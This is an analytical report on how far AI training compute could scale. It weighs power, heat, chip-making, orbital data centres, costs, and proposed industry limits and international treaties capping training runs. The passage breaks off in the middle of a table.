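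### Diverting what already exists

A more realistic goal would be to use a tenth of the world's electricity, or 370 gigawatts. That is nearly seven times what all data centres use now, but less than twice the 200 gigawatts that the American programme described above would add by 2035. Over 100 days, that much power would allow a training run of about 3×10³⁰ FLOP at 2026 efficiency, or 3×10³¹ with chips ten times as efficient. Signal delays between chips could already limit a run of that size.

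Money would be the easiest part. A tenth of world output, or $12 trillion a year, would pay for 240 to 375 gigawatts of data centres annually at $32 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so one or two years of spending would be enough.

Chip factories couldn't keep up. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for TSMC, mentioned earlier, implies that the relevant production lines could make about 40 million H100s a year if they made nothing for phones or other computers. Those chips would draw about 60 gigawatts, including servers and cooling. At 2024 capacity, making enough chips to use the extra 315 gigawatts would take more than five years.

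*GATE* estimates how much more AI hardware would cost if it were built quickly. With its default settings, doubling the world's stock within a year costs ten times as much as the same hardware would at normal prices. That looks too high, since AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025 without costs rising anywhere near that much. But AI then used only a small part of the world's chip production, and a crash programme would need nearly all of it.

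Supplying the electricity would take about as long as making the chips. An extra 315 gigawatts comes to about 2,800 terawatt-hours a year, between four and five times the record growth in solar generation in 2025. Governments could get it sooner by taking power from factories and homes.

A commitment on the scale of a world war might devote half of the world's electricity to computing. The data centres would cost $59 trillion to $93 trillion, or 5–8% of today's world output every year for a decade. With chips ten times as efficient, they could perform 1.6×10³² FLOP in 100 days. Diverting existing electricity could not achieve much more than that without another large gain in efficiency.

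### How much computing can the planet cool?

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat. Today's energy use adds only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, so diverting it to computing would barely affect the climate. An energy supply many times larger would have a serious effect.

*GATE* sets a limit on the world's computing for this reason. It allows computing to use 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates into space, which it puts at 5×10²² joules a year, about 80 times today's energy use. At roughly the limit for conventional chips, this gives

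5×10²² joules × 4×10¹⁵ FLOP per joule = 2×10³⁸ FLOP a year

The limit takes effect gradually. In the model, people with enough hardware to perform 2×10³⁸ FLOP a year could use only half of it.

Extra heat equal to 1% of what the Earth radiates into space would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C. The Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre, so 1% is 2.4 watts. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature has to rise by about 0.25% for the Earth to radiate 1% more. The average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15 °C), and 0.25% of that is about 0.7 °C.

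The true figure would be higher because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect this to eventually cause about 3 °C of warming. At the same ratio, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 1.8 °C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

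GATE's figure of 5×10²² joules a year is somewhat more than 1%. It comes to 3.1 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by about 2.4 °C with feedbacks. The difference arises because GATE assumes heat escapes from a surface at 300 kelvin, but most of it escapes from colder air high above the ground.

This limit depends on how much warming people will accept, and GATE's documentation puts it anywhere from 8.6×10³⁴ to 5×10⁴¹ FLOP a year. The low end assumes today's energy use and less efficient chips. The high end would use as much energy as the Earth now radiates, which would warm the surface by more than 50 °C even before feedbacks. The limit depends just as much on chip efficiency. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which engineers will probably reach, the same 5×10²² joules would give 5×10³⁵ FLOP a year, 1/400 of GATE's central figure.

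The limit also rules out Sharma's planetary civilisation in its simplest form. Generating 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear power would add nearly 20 watts of heat per square metre, six times GATE's limit. This would warm the planet by almost 6 °C before feedbacks and perhaps 15 °C with them, although the usual ratio may not hold for such a large change.

Solar power is different because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. Panels over dark ground or the sea would add little heat. In a bright desert, the added heat could roughly equal the electricity generated, because sand reflects a third or more of the light and panels reflect only about a tenth.

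But the available land limits solar power. In a sunny place, a square metre of panel generates about 50 watts on average. Matching the world's current energy use would take about 400,000 square kilometres of panels, slightly less than the area of California. Reaching GATE's limit would take 32 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa. Generating 10¹⁶ watts would take 200 million, more than all the land on Earth.

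### How fast could energy supply grow?

Total energy use grew 1.7% in 2025. At that rate it would take about 370 years to grow 500-fold. Electricity grows faster, but in the IEA's outlook it does not quite double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

Solar power shows that one energy source can grow much faster than the total. If solar output kept growing 30% a year, it would match all of today's electricity around 2035, today's total energy use around 2041, and GATE's heat limit in the late 2050s. But new technologies often grow quickly from a small base and then slow down. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that wind and solar together grew fivefold over the past decade, or about 17% a year. At that rate, solar would take until about 2050 to match today's energy use.

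Material shortages would slow the growth of solar power but probably wouldn't stop it. Panels consist mostly of glass, aluminium and silicon, which are plentiful. Silver is the main exception. The solar industry already uses nearly a fifth of the world's annual supply, so a much larger industry would have to replace it with copper, which some manufacturers have begun to do. Because panels work only by day, data centres would also need huge numbers of batteries to keep their expensive chips running at night.

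### Could robots build it faster?

Forethought argues that industry could expand much faster once AI and robots can build chips, because the new chips would run more AI, which could direct more robots. It estimates that chip production could grow about 300,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. Raising AI's share of electricity from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30% would multiply production by 100, and capturing more solar energy would multiply it by another 3,000.

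Both factors now look too high. The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, closer to 1% of its electricity, so their share could perhaps rise 10- to 30-fold. 3,000 times today's energy use is 6×10¹⁶ watts, around two thirds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Ordinary panels convert less than a quarter of sunlight into electricity, so they couldn't generate that much even if they covered every continent and ocean.

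The argument about speed doesn't depend on those totals. In the first stage, which doesn't require robots, AI would direct human workers, for example by telling a beginner through an earpiece how to repair a machine. If that doubled each worker's output, made firms three times as productive and doubled the number of people doing manual work, physical production would rise about tenfold. In the second stage, robots would do all the physical work, including making more robots, so the supply of workers would no longer limit growth.

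Existing factories give a rough idea of how quickly such an economy could double. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they made only factories and equipment, they could double their capital in about two years. With AI managing them better, it might take one year.

The table applies different doubling times to total energy supply:

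| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years to GATE's heat limit (80-fold) | Years to 10¹⁶ watts (500-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 years | Growth in world energy use, 2025 | 260 | 370 |
| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots | 38 | 54 |
| 2 years | American factories' output and capital | 13 | 18 |
| 1 year | The same factories, managed by AI | 6 | 9 |

Some supporters expect doubling times to keep falling as robots get cheaper. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles between one and five times. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it is physically possible for complex things to copy themselves quickly. However, copying robots also requires making computer chips, which flies and rats don't need.

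There are good reasons to think that the one- and two-year figures are too optimistic:

- Factories can't make everything they need. They depend on mines, ports, power stations and chemical plants, many of which produce much less each year for every dollar of equipment.
- Some steps are slow no matter who does them. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, from the start of construction to production. The few companies that supply their machines would also have to expand.
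- A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. An energy supply that doubled every year with today's panels would have almost nothing left over for computing.
- People own the land and make the rules. Forethought deliberately sets such human constraints aside.

Better technology could weaken the first three objections. Past predictions that some essential material would halt economic growth have usually been wrong, because people found substitutes or new deposits. Even so, nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself without human workers, and the first few doublings seem more likely to take several years each than one year each.

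### A terawatt of chips a year

The most ambitious plan for making chips is Terafab, which Elon Musk announced in March 2026. According to Sharma, it aims to produce more than a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, with an initial investment of $55 billion and a projected total of $119 billion.

A terawatt of chips a year would be about 17 times what TSMC's relevant production lines could make in 2024, by the estimate above. Running one year's output would take more than a quarter of the world's electricity. At 2026 efficiency, those chips would have about 70 times the total computing power of all the AI chips sold through 2025. At current prices, the data centres to hold them would cost $32 trillion to $50 trillion, at least a quarter of annual world GDP.

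The chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla have started to build is much smaller. Its first phase, about 70 miles from Houston, will cost $16.8 billion and employ 3,000 people, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). That is about what a single advanced chip factory costs. According to the project's website, the two companies expect to need more than a terawatt of computing between them, which exceeds the entire current global supply. The website also mentions a possible expansion that would cost much more.

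Reports differ on when construction began. WOAI's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) dates the ground-breaking to August. Graves's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026) reported the ground-breaking in December, when SpaceX had filed for permits. Either way, the factory is still mainly a building site. On a typical chip factory's schedule, it would begin production in 2028 or 2029, and its first output would be a small fraction of a terawatt.

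Large projects often change between announcement and construction. In January 2025, Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, announced that it would spend $500 billion over four years. It aims for 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. Sharma notes reports from later in 2025 that it had partly switched from building capacity to leasing it.

### Data centres in orbit

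Terafab is intended partly to supply data centres in space. A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight, so each panel produces roughly ten times as much energy as a typical one on the ground. The satellite needs no land, and its waste heat goes into space instead of warming the Earth. Orbit is therefore the only place where computing could grow far beyond GATE's heat limit. Forethought estimates that capturing all of the Sun's output would provide about a billion times as much energy as capturing sunlight on Earth, though nobody has a practical plan for this.

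In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, followed in March with a proposal for 51,600. Musk predicted in January that within three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI.

The hardware in orbit is tiny by comparison. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four AI chips, which Google and Planet Labs launched on 1 October. Google will spend about a year testing how the chips cope with radiation and extreme temperatures. The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool, because the satellite can't get rid of heat quickly enough.

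Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. A radiator at 60 °C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides. Cooling a gigawatt would take at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, plus extra to offset the heat they absorb from the Sun and the Earth. The solar panels would cover about 2.5 square kilometres. Radiators and solar panels of this size are physically possible, but rockets would have to lift all of them.

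Launch now costs about $1,000 per kilogram, 95% less than in 2008, according to an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Suppose a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, which is very light by today's standards. Launching a gigawatt of computing would then cost $10 billion, while a gas power plant of the same capacity costs $2 billion to $3 billion. The launch price would have to fall to $200 or $300 per kilogram to match the cost of the plant, although satellites would save on fuel and land. The chips would cost much more than the launch in any case. In orbit, radiation can cause errors in their calculations, and technicians couldn't easily replace the ones that failed.

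At the same weight per watt, a terawatt of satellites would weigh 10 million tonnes. Launching them 100 tonnes at a time would take 100,000 flights, or about 270 a day for a year. If SpaceX spread that terawatt over its million satellites, each would need a megawatt, roughly ten times the power of the International Space Station.

Kiplinger's *Orbital Data Centers Are About To Be Put to the Test* calls the idea a long-term project with uncertain prospects, which seems fair. A few gigawatts in orbit by the late 2030s is plausible if launch prices keep falling. Orbital computing large enough to matter to the world's energy budget is probably several decades away.

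### Would the world ever agree to this?

Governments would need a very strong reason for a planetary commitment, most obviously a belief that only an enormous training run could produce some especially valuable AI. *GATE* gives this belief some support. By default, it assumes that training an AI able to do every task in the economy takes about 3×10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Its documentation caps future gains from better algorithms at 10,000-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another, so the run would need at least 3×10³¹ to 3×10³² FLOP of physical compute. With chips ten times as efficient as those of 2026, a 100-day run of that size would use between a tenth and all of today's world electricity.

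But the 3×10³⁶ figure comes from a 2020 estimate based largely on comparisons with the brain and evolution, and GATE's range runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Private companies would reach the low end by themselves, while all of today's electricity would be far too little to reach the high end. No government could responsibly ask its citizens for a tenth of their income based on such an uncertain number. Better evidence might come from AI's progress, if each tenfold increase in compute was still producing large and predictable benefits when private money ran out.

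A shared danger, such as a pandemic that only better AI could stop, might also unite governments. However, governments more often spend heavily because they fear one another. That fear would lead to several rival national efforts, which together might use as much energy as a planetary commitment but wouldn't pool their chips.

An agreement would have to include at least the United States, China and the European Union, which produce about three fifths of world output. It would also need Taiwan, which makes most of the leading chips, South Korea, which makes much of the memory, and the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Any of these members could hold up the project. They would have to decide where to put the computers, who controls the finished model and who may use it. Sharma points out that average computing per person could hide extreme inequality,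 and poorer countries would have good reason to ask what they would get for their money.

The record of smaller agreements isn't encouraging. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones deal with climate change, but reached that amount two years late. A tenth of world output is about 120 times that amount.

A planetary commitment would cost about $1,500 a year for every person alive, which is more than the average income in the poorest countries. If the money came out of other investment, the world would have to give up about 40% of the houses, roads, factories and hospitals it would otherwise build. Using a tenth of the world's electricity would mean higher bills or rationing until new power stations opened. People have accepted bigger sacrifices in wartime, but usually because they thought they would otherwise lose the war.

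An agreed commitment of a tenth of world output therefore has perhaps a one in a hundred chance of happening before 2050. Growth through automation is more likely to produce computing on that scale, because nobody has to agree to it. If AI and robots made factories and power plants much cheaper, each company or country would expand for its own benefit, and computing could pass 2 terawatts as a by-product of a much larger economy. The chance of that by 2050 is perhaps one in five, depending mainly on whether robots can soon do most physical work and whether local governments allow so much building.

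Even this route would eventually need an agreement, because one country's waste heat warms every other country. As energy use approached GATE's limit, governments would have to negotiate over heat much as they now do over carbon dioxide. They would also still be rivals, and no owner would have reason to hand over its chips for someone else's training run. The world's total computing could therefore grow to a planetary scale while the largest single model remained much smaller.

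## Could deliberate limits keep compute below what money and power allow?

In all three futures, whoever pays for AI wants as much compute as possible, but that may change. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own industry, and researchers have drafted treaties that would ban even training runs far smaller than the ones those companies already do.

### What the companies have proposed

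The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). All the signatories worked at companies building leading AI models, and Amodei was among them. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter would not itself limit compute, capability or timing.

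In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law. The law's most specific limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. This limits timing rather than compute, since the developer could start a much larger training run during the wait, as long as the new model didn't help with it. The law would also let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk, which could limit compute case by case.

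Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

These steps would probably have small effects. Lifland (2026) estimated them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a model of how AI speeds up its own development. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. These are all medians of very wide ranges. Lifland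 wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement, along with caps on the compute companies use for AI research.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future* by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty.

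### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always narrowed the choice to two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss described earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own figures.

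Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined those figures for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's code, so the change may reflect progress in programming more than in other skills.

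A limit on perplexity would restrict compute only indirectly. Developers can lower perplexity with more compute or with better methods, so a fixed limit would allow less compute in the main training stage as methods improved. A fixed compute cap would instead allow more capable models as methods improved, which is its weakness. One commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute alone because so much recent progress seems to come from efficiency.

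Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and it would push companies to move compute to reinforcement learning, where their total could keep growing. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

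Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The end of a word is easy to guess from its beginning, so smaller tokens lower the average perplexity without making the model better.

### Treaties that cap training compute

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead:

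- It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would take nearly three years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Some research on better algorithms would be illegal.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with seven others. The plans that set a strict cap put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest cap is only about twice Grok 4's training compute, so any of these caps would keep AI compute far below the limits of private investment.

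Existing laws don't cap compute. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models face extra duties, but developers are allowed to exceed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such rules rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

To enforce a treaty, inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing ones and check how their owners use them. Tracking new chips is the easiest of these tasks because only a few companies make the advanced processors, memory and chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. There they could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared job to see whether the results match. If all that failed, they could switch off the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)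 proposes first excluding computers too small for a large training run, to save effort.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The table shows what a developer would need to reach each cap in 100 days, assuming 35% utilisation for the H100s and 10¹² useful FLOP per joule for newer chips.

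| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power with newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 165 | 0.12 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,650 | 1.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 16,500 | 12 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 165,000 | 116 megawatts |
| 10²⁹ | 16.5 million | 11.6 gigawatts |

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP or more would therefore be fairly easy to check with overhead imagery, unless a developer split its run among many small sites. The chips for a 10²⁴ FLOP run would fit in an ordinary building, so inspectors would have to depend on sales records, informants and chip tracking. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.

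### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

As algorithms improve, the cap on training runs has to fall towards sizes that are hard to detect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. If the gain is 1.6-fold a year, this will take about ten years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training.

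Recent evidence suggests that the problem is already serious. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because 10²⁶ would miss capable models. According to the table above, a data centre near the smallest size that satellites can reliably find could train a model with that much compute.

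The disclosure worried supporters of treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter argues that it makes secret projects easier to run than a leading treaty plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that the required cap depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. The word "most" may not cover Anthropic's largest model, Fable, which he guesses took 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train. If better methods have since made training three times as efficient, matching Fable would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. He now expects Anthropic's delayed run to use about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of his earlier estimate for a leading 2027 model, though the new estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit.

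### Export controls and local opposition

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to keep China behind, not to slow AI as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China only 1.12 million of the H100-equivalents sold through 2025, about a thirteenth as many as the five big American cloud companies hold. Export controls aren't the only reason for the gap, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

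The controls have set Chinese models back much less than the gap in chips would suggest. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China pooled all 1.12 million chips, it could also complete a training run of about 7×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 13 times the compute used for Grok 4. The controls therefore limit the number of large projects China can run at once more than the size of its largest possible model.

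Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated in 2025 that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. But a developer that loses one site can usually build elsewhere or split a training run across several sites, so local opposition would limit the largest run only if it spread to most of the places with enough power.

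### The case against limits

Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks companies can build AI safely and that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he's right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting financial markets and giving up America's lead. They consider this worthwhile because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

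The other difficulty is that rivals may not slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all prefer to slow down but each fear doing so alone. Countries face the same problem. Amodei doesn't want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first, so he wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking an agreement with China. The two countries have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than inspecting each other's data centres.

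Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doesn't trust a company that is winning the race to set its speed. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones can. But some of Anthropic's requests would hurt Anthropic. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than most competitors'. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the law.

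Critics on the other side think the companies offer far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85.

A binding treaty that caps training compute has perhaps a one in twenty chance of taking effect before 2030. It would require the United States and China to trust inspections that neither now allows. Even the companies' milder proposals still aren't law. A serious accident could raise the odds of a treaty quickly.

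### How much smaller would a delay make the largest run?

Suppose a limit makes every size of training run arrive a fixed number of years late. In any given year, the largest run would then be smaller by

*(annual growth in training compute)^(years of delay)*

Epoch AI finds fivefold annual growth, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year. The last column uses the slower growth expected once private spending levels off.

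| Delay | At fivefold growth | At fourfold growth | At 1.34-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 times smaller | 4 times smaller | 1.3 times smaller |
| 3 years | 125 times smaller | 64 times smaller | 2.4 times smaller |
| 10 years | 10 million times smaller | 1 million times smaller | 19 times smaller |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a one-year delay would reduce a run forecast for 2030 from 2×10²⁹ FLOP to 4×10²⁸. A three-year delay would reduce it to 1.6×10²⁷, about three times the compute used to train Grok 4. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would reduce it by only about 17%, which is less than the error in most estimates of training compute.

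The ten-year figures for fast growth are unrealistic because money would run out long before then. If fivefold growth would otherwise have lasted three more years and then slowed to 1.34-fold, a ten-year delay starting now would make the largest run of 2036 smaller by

5³ × 1.34⁷ ≈ 970 times

Even that reduction might not last. If a rule stopped only large training runs, companies could keep buying chips to serve their customers. When the rule ended, a developer could immediately start a run as large as its chips allowed. After ten years of progress at 30% a year, each dollar of hardware would be about 14 times as productive. Two of the eight treaty plans would also cap chip production, which would slow compute growth even after the cap ended, because chipmakers would need years to build the missing factories.

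## How do the three futures compare when the same arithmetic is applied to each?

The estimates for the three futures use different dates, chips and run lengths, so they aren't directly comparable. To compare them, we assume that each future has a 100-day training run in 2035 on equally efficient chips, and that only the power supply differs. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not a forecast.

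### Three runs in 2035

We assume a useful efficiency of 2×10¹³ FLOP per joule, which chips would reach if they started from 10¹² in 2026 and improved by 40% a year, the faster of the two trends described earlier.

The private run gets 30 gigawatts, which is about the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The national run gets 200 gigawatts, the amount that the American programme described earlier would add by 2035. The planetary run gets 2,000 gigawatts, a tenth of the world's energy use and more than half of its electricity. For the private run,

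3×10¹⁰ watts × 2×10¹³ FLOP per joule × 8.64×10⁶ seconds ≈ 5×10³⁰ FLOP

The last two columns use the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter and assume dense models, in which every parameter is active.

| Future | Power (gigawatts) | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters (quadrillions) | Training tokens (quadrillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-bounded | 30 | 5×10³⁰ | 0.2 | 4 |
| National effort | 200 | 3.5×10³¹ | 0.5 | 11 |
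| Planetary commitment | 2,000 | 3.5×10³² | 1.7 | 34 |

The planetary run has 67 times the power of the private one but produces a model with only about 8 times the parameters.

There may not be enough data for the planetary run. It would need 34 quadrillion tokens, and the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030 is about 20 quadrillion. The run is also more than three times as large as the highest estimate of what signal delays would allow. A planetary commitment would therefore probably produce several models instead of one. These could be three models at the highest delay limit, or 67 the size of the private run. The national run falls within the estimated ranges for both the data and signal-delay limits, so it might be possible as a single run.

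A different model design could matter as much as the extra power. With a sparsity of 30 and 240 tokens per active parameter, the private run would produce a model with 60 trillion active parameters and 1.8 quadrillion in total, slightly more than the dense planetary model has. However, the private developer would need 14 quadrillion tokens instead of 4.

The illustration overstates the compute available in all three futures because it assumes every chip is a 2035 model. Chips bought evenly over seven years would have less than half that efficiency on average. This is the main reason the earlier estimate for the American programme was lower, at 8×10³⁰ to 1.6×10³¹ FLOP.

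This arithmetic is especially likely to overstate what private companies could do. A run of 5×10³⁰ FLOP needs the equivalent of about 860 million H100s. If spending levels off after 2027, that would be 27% of all the AI computing power sold by 2035, whereas the largest runs today probably use 2–8%. A run this large would require companies to keep raising their spending, or one developer to control a far larger share of the world's chips.

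### What would the runs cost?

Published figures for the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the investment bank Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives $35 billion to $60 billion for a data centre on the ground.

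The next table uses the full range of $30 billion to $60 billion. It spreads the private cost over five years, the national cost over seven and the planetary cost over ten.

| Future | Cost to build | Cost per year | Share of today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-bounded | $0.9–1.8 trillion | $180–360 billion | 0.15–0.3% of world output |
| National effort | $6–12 trillion | $0.9–1.7 trillion | 3–6% of US output |
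| Planetary commitment | $60–120 trillion | $6–12 trillion | 5–10% of world output |

The private project would be hugely expensive for one developer, but not absurdly so. Its annual cost would be 12–24% of what the nine largest cloud companies together are expected to spend in 2027, according to a TrendForce forecast reported by Telecompaper.

These costs could rise. If each year chips become 40% more efficient but a dollar buys only 30% more computing, a gigawatt of chips gets about 8% more expensive annually and costs nearly twice as much by 2035. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia's high figure already reflected later generations of chips. Memory has also become much more expensive since those 2025 estimates. TrendForce expects it to account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, according to Evertiq.

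On the other hand, the chips can do other work before and after the run. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year in total, including electricity, staff and replacing servers as they age. The figure rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. At $8.5 billion a year, 100 days cost about $2.3 billion per gigawatt. The private run would then cost about $70 billion, the national one $470 billion and the planetary one $4.7 trillion.

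Seventy billion dollars is about a year of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. It also looks modest compared with the trend in training costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the cost of hardware and energy for the largest runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. To reach $70 billion by 2035, it would then need to grow only 1.7-fold a year.

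However, these lower prices apply only if someone pays to use the chips for the rest of the year. That should be possible for 30 gigawatts, because companies could sell the computing to customers. For 2,000 gigawatts, the full cost is $17 trillion a year, or 14% of world output, and the work done in the other 265 days would have to be worth most of that.

### The same power in 2050

By 2050 the efficiency of the chips is much harder to guess. Three values cover most of the plausible range:

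- In the low case, progress stops after one more tenfold gain, at 10¹³ useful FLOP per joule. That is half the value assumed above for 2035.
- In the trend case, efficiency improves by 26% a year and reaches 2.6×10¹⁴.
- In the near-limit case, it reaches 6.6×10¹⁴, the estimated limit for conventional chips doing 4-bit arithmetic with today's utilisation and overheads.

Growth of 40% a year would pass that limit around 2045, so it can't continue until 2050 without a new kind of hardware. Ho and colleagues, who estimated the underlying limit, give a 50% chance that conventional chips stop improving before they reach it.

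The table shows the training compute in FLOP if the power stays the same and the run again lasts 100 days.

| Power | Low | Trend | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
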